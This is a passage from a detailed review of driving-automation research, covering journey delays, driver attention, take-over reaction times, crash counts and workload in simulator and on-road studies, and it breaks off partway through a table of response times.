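The 49 participants averaged about 37 years old, and all drove more than 6,000 miles a year. They sat in a Jaguar cab inside a dome four metres across, where projectors showed the road ahead across 250 degrees of their view. The dome tilted and slid along rails.

Each person made two drives of about 45 minutes on a three-lane motorway, one manual and one with automation available. Both drives included a 20.4-mile section in light traffic (500 vehicles an hour in each lane) and another in heavy traffic (1,500). The researchers recorded no data in the 6.8 miles between the sections, where the traffic level changed. They counterbalanced the order of the drives and of the traffic levels.

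The automated car stayed in the centre of its lane and drove at the 70 mph speed limit until it caught up with a slower vehicle, which it then followed at a gap of 1.5 seconds. It could not change lanes, so to overtake, drivers had to switch the system off, steer out and back themselves, and press a button to switch it on again. Turning the wheel by more than 3° or pressing the brake switched the system off.

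The researchers told participants to imagine an unrushed journey and to hand control to the car as soon as they felt comfortable. They supplied magazines, hand-held games, a radio and a choice of films, which participants could use whenever they thought it appropriate. In today's terms, these instructions fall between Level 2 and Level 3, because drivers were supposed to supervise the car but were also allowed to watch a film.

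### Where the time went

With automation, the average section took 1,101 seconds instead of 1,029, and mean speed fell from 72.0 to 66.9 mph. Drivers took longer because they rarely overtook. The share of time they spent in the right-hand lane, which British drivers use for overtaking, fell from 32.3% to 13.3%, while the share in the middle lane rose from 49.5% to 71.5%. According to Jamson and colleagues, drivers using automation could have matched the average manual speed even in heavy traffic, but they stayed behind slower vehicles.

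The set speed accounts for part of the difference. Driving 20.4 miles at a steady 70 mph takes 1,049 seconds. Manual drivers took 20 seconds less because they averaged more than the speed limit, so the automated car would have finished behind them even on an empty road. The other 52 seconds of the delay came from driving below 70 mph in traffic. If the researchers had chosen 75 mph, the drive would have taken 979 seconds on an empty road, and the automated car might have finished first.

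The set speed may also explain why heavy traffic slowed manual drivers more than automated ones. Manual drivers averaged 72 mph over both traffic levels and were slower in heavy traffic, so they must have averaged more than 72 in light traffic. Heavy traffic could therefore slow them more than it slowed a car that normally stopped accelerating at 70. The researchers instead linked the difference to earlier evidence that automation evens out the flow of traffic.

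Jamson, Merat and colleagues (2013) gave a fuller account of the same experiment in *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions*. They acknowledged that the setting may have exaggerated the delay, because drivers had no reason to hurry, the instructions encouraged them to use the system, and they had only 15 to 20 minutes to get used to it. Someone late for a flight would probably have overtaken more. The 7% delay therefore applies to one controller, one lane-change rule and one set of instructions, and is not a limit on how quickly an automated car can complete a journey.

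### Larger margins, less attention

The researchers also recorded how closely the car approached other traffic and what its driver was doing.

| Measure | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a time to collision below 20 seconds | 8.26% | 5.82% |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| Time with eyes closed | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Gaze on the centre of the road | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| DVD use | 2.6% | 32.5% |
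| Radio use | 41.1% | 54.1% |

A driver closing at 5 mph on a car 45 metres ahead has a time to collision of 20 seconds, which is not a near miss. However, Jamson and colleagues found almost identical results with thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 seconds. Because the automated drive lasted longer, the percentages slightly overstate the improvement. Exposure fell from about 85 to 64 seconds per section, a reduction of about a quarter.

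The improvement was largely confined to light traffic, and in heavy traffic the automated car did about as well as manual drivers. The controller could brake at no more than 0.2 g (about 2 metres per second squared), so the gap sometimes fell well below 1.5 seconds when the vehicles ahead slowed. Some of the benefit in light traffic may have come from the same reluctance to overtake that lengthened the journey, because drivers often close on the car in front when preparing to overtake.

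The drop in heart rate is more convincing than in earlier experiments, because here the order of the drives varied. But it may reflect less physical effort at the wheel and pedals rather than less stress.

The researchers measured how much of each three-minute period drivers spent with their eyes at least 75% closed. The average rose from about three seconds to seven, which they interpreted as a sign of fatigue. Looking down at a DVD screen also lowers the eyelids, so watching films may explain some of the increase. Both explanations fit the finding that drivers using automation closed their eyes less in heavy traffic, when they also looked at the road more.

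Jamson and colleagues found that return of attention encouraging, and argued that people can enjoy a film and still respond when supervision becomes more demanding. But danger does not always come with heavy traffic. A driver on a quiet motorway can still meet a stationary queue, as in Lena Nilsson's 1995 experiment, and the Leeds drivers watched the road least when it was quiet. Jamson and colleagues also argued that entertainment may relieve some of the fatigue of monitoring a machine, but the experiment could not test this because every automated drive offered entertainment.

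The measurements don't show whether automation made the drive safer overall. The larger margins were recorded while the controller was working. Drivers would have had to notice if it stopped working, but it never did, so the gaze and eye-closure figures don't show whether they would have noticed. The researchers managed the traffic so that the controller could always slow down in time, and drivers' inattention therefore had no consequences. They thought this lack of danger had probably increased drivers' confidence in the system.

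People may become less attentive as they get used to automation. In the RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019), participants using a Level 3 system directed about 70% of their visual attention to phones and other devices on the first day and more than 80% on the fifth. Wörle and Metz (2023) were surprised when about half the participants in one of their simulator experiments slept during Level 3 driving. Level 3 does not permit sleep, because a sleeping driver could miss a take-over request.

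### When drivers do overtake

The Leeds delay may arise because taking back control makes each overtaking manoeuvre slower. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing* (2018), Madigan, Louw and Merat tested this with 29 drivers in the same simulator. On each of three drives, a vehicle pulled into the driver's lane 12 times, about 180 metres ahead and travelling 20 mph slower. The researchers told drivers to overtake it every time.

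On the manual drive, drivers took an average of 6.00 seconds to indicate after the slower vehicle appeared, compared with 7.08 seconds when they had to switch the automation off to overtake. On the third drive, indicating made the car change lanes by itself, and they took 5.90 seconds. Madigan and colleagues classed this system as Level 3, although drivers had to keep monitoring it.

The extra second cannot explain much of the 2011 delay. Mean speed in the 40 seconds after the slower vehicle appeared did not differ significantly between manual driving and the system that drivers had to switch off. Drivers in 2011 therefore probably lost time because they did not attempt some overtaking manoeuvres. Madigan and colleagues removed that choice by instructing drivers to overtake, and noted that they could not tell whether drivers would have done so without the instruction.

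Switching the system off made the manoeuvre rougher. Peak sideways acceleration averaged 0.88 metres per second squared, compared with 0.73 in manual driving. The design may have contributed, because drivers often switched the automation off by steering, and the system released control only after they had turned the wheel more than 2°. Sixty per cent of participants preferred the car that changed lanes itself, and 37% preferred the one they had to switch off.

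People also overtake less for reasons other than having to switch the system off. *The effects of adaptive cruise control (ACC) headway time*, published in 2022, reports two simulator experiments in which only the car's speed was automatic. Drivers were already steering, so they could pull out without taking back the wheel, but they still tended to overtake less often than in manual driving. In the first experiment, they also overtook less when ACC kept them three seconds behind the vehicle ahead rather than one. Perhaps a slower vehicle is less irritating from further back, or people accept the pace more readily once they no longer control the speed.

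### Cars that change lanes themselves

A more flexible system might avoid the delay. In *The impact of the presence and utilization policy of a dedicated lane*, Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2024) gave 48 people in a Delft simulator a car that could change lanes at the press of a button. Drivers could also adjust its speed in steps of 5 km/h and choose a headway of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers were studying motorway lanes reserved for automated vehicles, but they also recorded speeds on ordinary lanes.

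On those ordinary lanes, the automated car was slightly faster. It averaged 93.2 km/h where the limit was 100, compared with 92.0 for manual driving, and 99.0 compared with 97.5 where the limit was 120. At either limit, automation would save about 17 seconds over the length of a Leeds section. When drivers were free to use automation on ordinary lanes, they let the car carry out 54 of their 82 overtakes.

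This evidence only suggests that the delay disappears. The speeds cover only the time when the car was within three seconds of the vehicle ahead, and Razmi Rad and colleagues did not test whether the small differences could be due to chance. Drivers also chose when to use automation, so the traffic may have differed between automated and manual driving. Automatic lane changes could also add some time, since drivers accepted gaps about 0.6 seconds shorter when they overtook manually.

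*Driving with and without automation on the motorway* (2020) describes a test in real traffic near Wolfsburg, Germany. The prototype overtook slower vehicles without the driver's help, at up to 130 km/h. Twenty-one people completed a 95 km route both with and without the system, but because of technical problems, speed was fully recorded for only 12. Seven of the 12 had a lower average speed with automation, and five had a higher one. A sample this small could easily be insufficient to detect a delay as large as the one at Leeds.

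The prototype narrowed the differences in speed between drivers. Their averages ranged from 93.8 to 124.9 km/h without it and from 97.2 to 115.6 km/h with it, as normally fast drivers slowed down and slow ones sped up. Parts of the route had no speed limit. One participant reached 175 km/h manually but could not exceed 130 km/h with automation, so the system's speed cap mattered more for that driver than its ability to overtake.

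Letting the car overtake also created problems that would not appear in a simulator with well-behaved traffic. Observers counted 32 conflicts on the automated drives, compared with three that drivers caused on the manual ones. In a conflict, the car came within about a second of a collision before somebody took evasive action. Most involved lane changes in which the prototype failed to detect another driver's indicator or movement. In four cases, it tried to move into a lane that other vehicles already occupied. A safety driver sat beside the participant throughout, ready to intervene.

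### Time lost and time freed

A longer journey may be no worse if the person in the car can do something else. At Leeds, automation added 72 seconds to each section. If the DVD figures represent shares of driving time, people also watched about five and a half more minutes of film per section. At Level 2, they would be watching when they should be supervising the car, while at Level 3 they would be free to watch.

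People say they would accept a much longer delay than the Leeds drivers experienced. In *Engaging in Activities while in an Automated Car*, Lehtonen, Malin and colleagues (2024) analysed survey answers from 7,769 people in eight European countries. The survey described a Level 3 car and asked how much longer a trip could take if the car did the driving. For a 30-minute trip, the median answer was 33%, or ten extra minutes, whereas a 7% delay would add only two. For a two-hour trip, the median was about 21%, or 25 minutes.

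Those who expected to read, send messages or use digital media accepted more extra time, but an interest in resting made no difference. Respondents were answering about a car that few of them could have tried. The Leeds participants accepted an actual delay, but only in a simulator, on a journey where nobody was waiting for them.

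## 2013 to 2026: do drivers crash more after taking back control?

The Leeds drivers took back control when they wanted to overtake. In a take-over experiment, the car signals the driver to take control, usually because of a hazard that the automation is not designed to handle. Researchers have run dozens of these experiments since 2013. Most have found that drivers react later and come closer to the hazard after automated driving than when driving manually. It is much less certain that they crash more, because few experimenters counted crashes and even fewer had a manual group for comparison.

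### From request to evasive action

In a typical experiment, the take-over request is a tone that sounds as an obstacle comes into view, often with a change of symbol on the dashboard. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would hit the obstacle.

McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, reviewed 83 papers on take-overs and found that the time budget averaged about eight seconds and was most often seven. They divide the driver's response into three simultaneous processes: looking back at the road and searching it, returning hands and feet to the controls, and working out what is wrong and what to do. Any of the three can be the slowest. A driver who is eating, for example, may decide to steer before finding somewhere to put the food. After the first action, the driver watches its effect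 and makes corrections. To avoid a crash, the driver must choose a suitable action and do all of this within the time budget.

Drivers may need far longer to regain full control than to make their first movement. McDonald and colleagues describe an experiment by Merat and colleagues in which the automation switched off once drivers had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. The drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it.

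Manual drivers would not normally receive a request to take back control, but the experimenter can play them the same tone so that any difference between the groups comes from the automated drive. Without the tone, the experiment measures the combined effect of automation and its warning. Both comparisons are useful, but they can give different results.

Many takeover experiments have had no manual group. Happee, Gold and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres*, looked for existing data on swerves and emergency braking both after automation and in manual driving. They found that most recent studies had no manual condition, so they combined two experiments that had one.

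### A blocked lane at 120 km/h

Both experiments used the same moving-base simulator and the same automation. In the earlier experiment, published by Gold and colleagues in 2013, participants travelled in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway behind another vehicle. That vehicle swerved into the middle lane, revealing a crash 167 or 233 metres ahead. At 120 km/h, they would have reached it in five or seven seconds. Participants in the automated car had been searching for symbols on a screen and heard a tone when the crash came into view. The manual drivers had no side task and heard no tone.

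Radlmayr and colleagues published the second experiment in 2014. Each of their 48 participants met four blocked lanes, about seven minutes apart, and always had seven seconds to respond. One event took place in dense traffic, where the neighbouring lanes cleared only after two or three seconds. The participants formed three equal groups, all of which heard the tone. One group drove manually while doing the n-back memory task, one did the same task in an automated car, and one searched for symbols on a screen in an automated car.

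Happee and colleagues analysed 243 events from the two experiments:

| Group | Events | First steering or braking | Minimum time to collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold: manual, no side task, no tone | 15 | 1.59 s | 2.39 s | 0 |
| Gold: automated, visual search | 43 | 2.24 s | 1.73 s | 0 |
| Radlmayr: manual, memory task | 62 | 1.78 s | 2.87 s | 0 |
| Radlmayr: automated, memory task | 61 | 2.40 s | 2.37 s | 0 |
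| Radlmayr: automated, visual search | 62 | 2.41 s | 1.94 s | 4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two groups that did the memory task, because they got the same warning and differed only in whether the driver or the automation had been driving. Drivers who had been using automation acted about 0.6 seconds later, and their minimum time to collision was half a second shorter. Happee and colleagues estimated the delay at 0.64 seconds across the whole data set, after adjusting for traffic, practice and the type of side task. Dense traffic delayed drivers by about the same amount.

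Looking away from the road did not add to the delay. Participants who had been searching a screen began steering or braking just as quickly as those who had been doing the memory task, most of whom kept their eyes on the road. But the screen-search group came closer to the obstacle, even after the researchers adjusted for the time left when each driver first acted. They may have started to brake before they fully understood the scene.

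A difference of 0.64 seconds matters more when the time budget is shorter. At 120 km/h the car covers 21 metres in that time. With a budget of seven seconds, a driver who begins to brake after 1.78 seconds must slow at 3.2 metres per second squared to stop before the obstacle, compared with 3.6 for one who begins after 2.40 seconds. Both are well within the simulated car's limit of about 11. With a budget of five seconds and the same reaction times, the figures rise to 5.2 and 6.4.

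In Gold's experiment, manual drivers mostly steered round the obstacle and hardly slowed down, with an average minimum speed of 114 km/h. Drivers who had been using automation braked to an average minimum of 86 km/h. McDonald and colleagues suggest that drivers may brake after a take-over to give themselves more time to decide. Braking is sensible when there is no other traffic, as in Gold's experiment, but could be dangerous with another vehicle close behind.

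Once they began to steer, drivers who had been using automation were about as precise as the others. Both groups cleared the obstacle by roughly a metre and overshot the new lane by similar amounts. The automation group steered somewhat harder, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for that group's later start.

All four collisions happened after automated driving, a rate of 2.4% (4 of 166), compared with none in 77 manual events. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Even if manual drivers had a true collision rate of 3.8%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 77 events. All four collisions were in the group that had been searching a screen, a task no manual group did. Two happened at low speed, when drivers who had stopped just short of the obstacle tried to squeeze past it.

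The analysis may also have missed some failures. Happee and colleagues were studying the quality of evasive manoeuvres, so they excluded events in which the driver made no such manoeuvre or passed the obstacle on the hard shoulder. Anyone who hit the obstacle without trying to avoid it would not appear in the table.

The near-miss figures are firmer evidence of a difference, although their exact values depend on when measurement stops. Happee and colleagues measured time to collision until the whole front of the car had entered the new lane. When they instead stopped measuring as soon as the car was pointing clear of the obstacle, the minimum was about 1.5 seconds longer for the same manoeuvres. Automation significantly shortened the minimum time to collision under either definition.

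### Drivers who crash act late

Four collisions are also too few to show how people crash. *Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues at Leeds, 2017) reports 16 from a harder test, with 75 drivers in five groups of 15. While the car drove itself, one group had a clear view of the road, one saw it through light artificial fog and one through heavy fog. A fourth group did a spoken memory task with a clear view, and the fifth answered quiz questions projected over heavy fog. After 100 seconds, the fog or task stopped and an alert indicated that the automation was uncertain. The drivers had to decide for themselves whether to take over.

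In two of the six events on each drive, the car ahead braked hard three seconds after the alert, and a driver who did nothing would hit it about three seconds after that. In the other four, the car ahead sped up or moved out of the way, so an alert did not always mean danger.

The researchers timed when drivers switched off the automation, by pressing a button, turning the wheel or touching the brake, and when they began braking or steering in a way clearly meant to avoid a crash. Drivers with a clear view and no task switched off the automation 3.7 seconds after the alert on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for those who had been in heavy fog without a task. But all five groups began their evasive action at about the same time, between 4.7 and 5.1 seconds after the alert. Drivers who took over sooner had mostly just held the wheel for longer before they braked or steered to avoid a crash.

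Drivers who took a long time to switch off the automation were no more likely to crash, but those who acted late in the development of the hazard were. In every collision, the driver began to act after the time to collision had fallen below about 3.3 seconds. Some drivers who acted just as late avoided a crash by steering, while every driver who crashed had only braked. Steering can still avoid a collision when it is too late to stop, provided the next lane is empty.

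This finding seems to conflict with the Munich-led analysis by Happee and colleagues, in which a later first action was associated with a smaller safety margin, but largely because the two studies defined the driver's response differently. Happee and colleagues ignored light touches of the brake and early movements of the wheel that did not lead to a lane change, so their measure is closer to the start of evasive action at Leeds than to the moment when drivers switched the automation off. Both experiments suggest that designing a car to get the driver's hands back on the wheel quickly will not necessarily make it safer.

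All 16 collisions happened the first time a driver met the braking car. With 75 drivers, the collision rate was at least 21% for the first event and zero in the analysed cases from the second. Twelve of the 16 drivers who crashed had not yet done the experiment's manual drive, so even this milder practice may have helped those who did it first.

Louw and colleagues do not report how the participants performed on that manual drive, and the car ahead never braked critically during it. With no manual crash rate to compare with the 21%, it is unclear whether automation caused the crashes.

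### Time budgets, phones and practice

Drivers take longer to react when they have more time. McDonald and colleagues compared average take-over times in studies with time budgets from 3 to 30 seconds and found that each extra second lengthened the take-over time by 0.27 seconds. Gold and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.33 seconds for budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds. In Gold's 2013 experiment, drivers first acted after 1.81 seconds when they had five seconds and after 2.38 seconds when they had seven. An extra second of warning therefore gives drivers roughly 0.7 seconds more to steer or brake.

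Take-over time therefore depends partly on how the experiment is set up. If drivers average three seconds when they have plenty of time, that does not show they need three seconds. Drivers in manual control also respond later when they have more time, by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each extra second before a rear-end collision. Louw and colleagues suggest that people respond to how fast an obstacle grows in their field of view. A stalled car 233 metres away spans less than one degree and grows too slowly for a driver travelling at 120 km/h to judge the time to collision. According to Happee and colleagues, the driver can judge it only about 1.5 seconds later.

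Given enough time to take back control, drivers who have been using automation may perform as well as manual drivers. Miles and Strybel (2020), in *Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles and Smart Technologies*, cite an experiment by Damböck and colleagues that gave drivers four, six or eight seconds. Drivers did better with each increase, and with eight seconds they performed no differently from manual drivers. The studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed likewise found more crashes and harsher braking and steering when drivers had less time. A difference of a few seconds can therefore change whether automation appears harmless or dangerous in an experiment.

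Side activities delay take-over most when they occupy the hands. According to McDonald and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of 129 studies found that holding a phone or another object could add up to 1.6 seconds to the take-over time. The driver has to find a place for the device and put it down. Results for activities that leave the hands free are mixed, and several studies found no delay.

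Traffic also slows drivers' take-over, but the delay does not rise steadily with traffic density. In the analysis by Gold and colleagues, take-over times were longest at about 16 vehicles per kilometre and shorter in both lighter and heavier traffic. This may be because drivers can see at once that an empty lane is safe or that a full one is not, but have to study a half-full lane.

Practice has one of the largest effects on take-over time. Zhang and colleagues found that the average time fell by 1.1 seconds between a person's first and second take-over. Miles and Strybel list several experiments on training. In one, with 110 participants, people with no preparation took 3.5 seconds for their first take-over and 2.3 seconds for their second, while those who had already read about take-overs and practised them took 2.3 seconds the first time. In another, people who had only read a user manual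 took 6.7 seconds, and those who had practised in a simulator took about half as long.

Repeated take-overs make it harder to apply these results to real traffic. Experimenters often give each person several, sometimes within an hour, to collect more data. Someone who owns a reliable automated car might go months without an emergency request to take over, and so would be more like an unpractised participant each time.

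### Which drivers collide?

The evidence on whether older or younger drivers are more likely to crash after a take-over is contradictory. McDonald and colleagues describe one experiment in which drivers aged 60 to 79 had fewer collisions than those aged 19 to 28, and another in which drivers aged 60 to 81 had more than those aged 20 to 35. In the first, the older drivers braked more and kept a longer time to collision. In their pooled analysis, Gold and colleagues found no significant effect of age on the chance of a crash.

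Findings on trust are equally mixed. In one experiment, people who trusted the automation more took longer to respond and crashed more often, while in another, greater trust was associated with fewer crashes. Trust changes with experience, so the timing of the trust questions may explain part of the disagreement. A crash may also lower a participant's trust in the car.

Most studies found that tired drivers take over about as quickly as alert ones, but tired drivers tend to brake instead of steering after a take-over request, which could be dangerous in a scene like the one at Leeds. Alcohol has clearer effects, slowing the take-over and making the driving that follows less steady, as it does in manual driving.

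Few of these studies counted crashes. In their review, McDonald and colleagues list only seven that used crash rates to measure take-over quality. When they compare emergencies after automation with emergencies during manual driving, they cite many studies that found slower reactions or less stable steering after automation, but only one, from 2015, that found a higher crash rate.

### Time, crashes and workload in one experiment

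At California State University, Long Beach, Miles and Strybel ran one of the few take-over experiments to record speed, crashes and mental workload together. Participants sat in a bucket seat with a video-game steering wheel and saw the road through a virtual-reality headset. Most were students, and the average age was 24. Of the 37 people who took part, 32 remained after some became ill or dizzy and one did not follow the instructions.

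Each person drove four tracks manually and four with automation, in an order that varied between participants. Every track was 17.5 miles of three-lane motorway. Four times on each track, a traffic cone or an overturned car appeared in the centre lane about 215 metres ahead. On the automated tracks, the car avoided two of the four obstacles by itself and signalled the driver to take over for the other two with a tone and a red light on the steering wheel. The participants therefore had to avoid 512 obstacles in manual driving and 256 after a take-over request, 768 in all.

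They hit nine of them, a rate of 1.2%. The other results seemed to favour the take-over:

| Measure | Manual driving | After a take-over |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at start of manoeuvre | 93 mph | 76 mph |
| Distance to obstacle at start | 144 m | 147 m |
| Time to obstacle at start | 3.60 s | 4.31 s |
| Distance to obstacle once clear of it | 72 m | 97 m |
| Time to obstacle once clear of it | 1.88 s | 2.88 s |
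| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 34 | 28 |

Drivers finished moving out of the obstacle's path a second earlier after a take-over. Miles and Strybel concluded that take-overs may improve performance in some cases. This was surprising because the four earlier comparisons in their literature review had found worse performance after automation, by an average of 15%.

Most of the improvement came from lower speed. The researchers had asked everyone to drive at 80 mph, but manual drivers went faster, and sped up further as the session went on. They may have wanted to finish sooner, or misjudged their speed in a headset that gave no sense of motion. After a take-over, drivers kept to the speed the car had been travelling at. Both groups started to steer at almost the same distance from the obstacle, so the slower drivers had more time before reaching it.

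We can estimate the size of this effect from the averages. At 76 mph, the manual drivers' 144 metres would have given them 4.24 seconds instead of 3.60. This difference accounts for 0.64 seconds of the one-second advantage, assuming they would still have started steering at the same distance. Another 0.29 seconds came from a quicker lane change, which took 1.43 seconds after a take-over and 1.72 in manual driving. A quicker lane change clears the obstacle sooner but may also mean a sharper swerve. The remaining 0.07 seconds came from starting to steer slightly further from the obstacle.

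The warning is a second confound, because drivers on the automated tracks heard a tone as the obstacle appeared, while manual drivers had to notice the obstacle themselves. The tone always signalled an obstacle, so after one or two take-overs, participants could prepare to swerve as soon as they heard it. Radlmayr and colleagues had dealt with this by playing the tone to their manual drivers too.

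Even with the warning, drivers may have reacted more slowly after automation. If the obstacle always appeared 215 metres ahead, manual drivers travelled 71 metres before they began to steer, which takes 1.7 seconds at 93 mph. After a take-over request, drivers travelled 68 metres, which takes 2.0 seconds at 76 mph. The difference of 0.3 seconds is smaller than the 0.64 seconds Happee and colleagues found, but in the same direction. This estimate is rough because it uses average speeds and distances.

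The researchers gave the participants no side activity, such as reading or using a phone. This made the test easier than most take-over experiments, and easier than taking back control of a Level 3 car while answering emails.

Speed also determined how long the drives took. Miles and Strybel give a single figure of 12 minutes per track for both conditions. If drivers held the speeds in the table throughout, a manual track would have taken 11.3 minutes and an automated one 13.8, or 22% longer. As at Leeds, the automated car's set speed contributed to the longer drive.

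The six-point difference in workload was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Its 95% confidence interval, from about zero to 12 points, includes both the ten-point reduction in the experiments by researchers other than Young and Stanton and almost no reduction. People who trusted the automation more reported a lower workload on the automated tracks, perhaps because they spent less effort watching it.

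### Nine crashes

Miles and Strybel do not say how many of the nine crashes happened in each condition, the result most relevant to whether take-overs are dangerous. Someone might be able to work this out from the public data. Its catalogue entry, the Pacific Southwest Region University Transportation Center's *Replication Data for: Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, lists a file with measurements for each manoeuvre.

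The split between manual crashes and crashes after take-overs would probably be weak evidence on whether drivers crash more after taking back control. With twice as many manual obstacles as take-overs, equal risk would produce about six manual crashes and three after take-overs. Any split from eight manual crashes and one after a take-over to three manual crashes and six after take-overs would be consistent with equal risk at the 5% level. Only a more extreme split, such as nine manual crashes and none after take-overs, would be significant.

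The manual crash rate would also need correcting, because manual drivers often ignored the instruction to stay in the centre lane. Participants were already in another lane before 18% of the obstacle manoeuvres. A driver in the left lane cannot easily hit a cone in the centre lane, so these cases increase the number of obstacles counted without adding much risk. The timing results in the table exclude both these cases and the crashes.

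Overall, there were 9 collisions in 768 manoeuvres, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 2.2% for the collision rate. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the manoeuvres as independent. Only 32 people drove, each completing 24 manoeuvres, so one or two careless drivers could have caused most of the collisions.

When crashes are this rare, comparing two conditions requires a very large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the crash rate from 1.2% to 2.4%, an experimenter would need about 1,900 staged conflicts in each condition. That would take nearly 4,000 participants if each person met only one hazard, so that nobody could learn from an earlier one. A harsher scene, in which more drivers crash, requires fewer participants. Detecting a difference between 10% and 21%, the kind of rate that Louw and colleagues recorded, would take about 170 people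 in each group.

### From staged conflicts to miles of traffic

The 32 participants each covered eight simulated tracks of 17.5 miles, for a total of 4,480 miles. Ordinary driving in the United States produces about four police-reported crashes per million miles, or about 0.02 over that distance. The participants had nine, about 500 times as many.

The experimenters put a cone or an overturned car in the way every 5.8 miles on average, far more often than drivers meet such obstacles on real motorways, so the participants' crash rate per mile does not mean they were 500 times worse than ordinary drivers. With a collision rate of 1.2% per obstacle, drivers who met one only every 2,900 miles or so would have four crashes per million miles.

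The two counts also include different events. Half of the obstacles were traffic cones, and few people would report hitting a cone to the police. But the participants could not crash in most of the ways that real drivers do. The simulation had no junctions or pedestrians, and the other traffic kept its distance.

Forecasting crashes in a real automated car also requires knowing how often the car hands an emergency to its driver, which take-over experiments can't measure. Miles and Strybel quote 2018 figures for two companies' test cars. Waymo reported one human intervention every 5,600 miles, while Uber's cars averaged one every 13. If every intervention were as dangerous as an obstacle in the Long Beach simulator, Waymo's cars would have about two crashes per million miles from this cause and Uber's about 900. Most interventions are probably far less urgent than that, so both estimates are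 too high. But drivers equally skilled at taking over would still crash more than 400 times as often in Uber's cars as in Waymo's.

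## 2016 to 2026: workload measured again in real cars

By 2014, nearly all the evidence that automation lowers workload had come from simulators. Carmakers then began to sell cars that could steer themselves on motorways, so researchers could repeat the comparison in real traffic. In one Dutch experiment, owners of these cars rated supervising much easier than driving, and the difference was about as large as the simulator studies had suggested. First-time users often notice little difference, and results from side tasks suggest that supervising takes slightly more mental effort than driving.

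### Owners and newcomers on Dutch motorways

*Automated driving reduces perceived workload* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) reports on 16 people tested in a Tesla Model S. Eight owned Teslas, and seven of them used Autopilot, the car's Level 2 system, every day. The other eight had never used driving automation, not even adaptive cruise control.

Each participant drove both manually and with Autopilot on each of two roads. One was the eastern side of Amsterdam's ring road, which has dense traffic and many junctions. The other was a straight, quiet motorway between Almere and Lelystad, where participants had to stay in the right-hand lane and usually ended up behind a lorry at about 85 km/h. Each of the four drives lasted about ten minutes. For half of that time, participants also did the detection-response task, with a tone as the signal. After each drive, they filled in the NASA-TLX,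 which the researchers scored as a plain average.

Lane changes slowed responses by about a quarter of a second. The researchers therefore left out tones that coincided with a lane change, slow traffic or a driver switching the automation on or off without being asked. Some data were missing, which left ratings from 15 people and response times from 14.

| Drivers and road | Rating, manual | Rating, Autopilot | Response time, manual | Response time, Autopilot |
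|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, ring road | 48 | 24 | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Owners, quiet motorway | 32 | 10 | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Newcomers, ring road | 43 | 43 | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Newcomers, quiet motorway | 30 | 25 | 420 ms | 451 ms |

Owners rated their workload 23 points lower with Autopilot, while newcomers' ratings hardly changed. But responses were on average 38 milliseconds slower with Autopilot, and owners did no better than newcomers. By comparison, driving manually slows responses by about 52 milliseconds relative to not driving, according to ISO's figures.

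Automation slowed responses by 64 milliseconds on the ring road and 13 on the quiet motorway. This suggests supervising the automation is harder in complex traffic, but with so few drivers the difference between the roads could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Drivers also missed slightly more tones with Autopilot, but that difference was not significant.

On the ring road, the owners rated their workload half as high with Autopilot as without it, although they took 57 milliseconds longer to respond. Less steering and braking cannot fully explain the lower ratings, because the owners also rated their mental demand lower.

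Stapel and colleagues thought underload was unlikely to explain the slow responses, although drowsy drivers also respond slowly. Participants did not report feeling sleepier with Autopilot, their responses did not slow over time, and automation slowed their responses most where they had the most to watch. The researchers concluded that drivers underestimate how much attention it takes to monitor the car.

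The owners' ratings may also have been too favourable. The researchers recruited them through a Tesla forum, and people may give low workload scores because they like their car. One of the eight owners was the experiment's safety instructor, who had already watched eight other people take part.

Stapel and colleagues called the extra load healthy, since it was only a little above that of manual driving and participants were supervising the car as they should. They worried that owners who feel they have attention to spare might use it for something else. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers sat in the car with participants and kept reminding them to stay attentive.

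### Small differences in Utah

Two larger studies for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, also found slower responses with supervised automation. The earlier one, *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), tested 71 people aged 21 to 64, most of them new to Level 2 systems. Each person drove one to four of the test cars, which were made by Cadillac, Nissan, Tesla and Volvo, on two motorways near Salt Lake City. One motorway was straight and busy, and the other was winding with less traffic.

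The researchers combined the detection-response task with other measures because a driver may respond slowly from either hard mental work or drowsiness. Drowsiness should lower the heart rate and strengthen alpha waves, a brain rhythm that is strongest when the eyes are closed. Concentrating harder on the road should do the opposite.

The results weakly suggested that drivers concentrated more with automation than in manual driving. They took 486 milliseconds to respond, compared with 474 in manual driving, and their alpha waves were about 5% weaker. They also felt more nervous, at 1.86 on a five-point scale compared with 1.68. Heart rate was almost identical, at about 73.5 beats a minute. One participant said that "you had to keep an eye on the vehicle to make sure" it behaved correctly.

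Automation explained at most 2.7% of the variation in any of these measures. The study was large enough to detect much smaller effects, so a substantial fall in mental load would probably have shown up. But Strayer and colleagues did not use the NASA-TLX, so it is unclear whether participants thought they were working less hard. They also banned phones and music, which may have kept people more attentive than they would be on their own.

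### After six weeks of commuting

New users might concentrate on the car only because it is unfamiliar. To find out, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation, lent each a car for six to eight weeks of commuting, and then tested them again (*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*). The test routes were the same two motorways.

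| Motorway and test | Manual | Automated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, before | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| Straight, after | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| Winding, before | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
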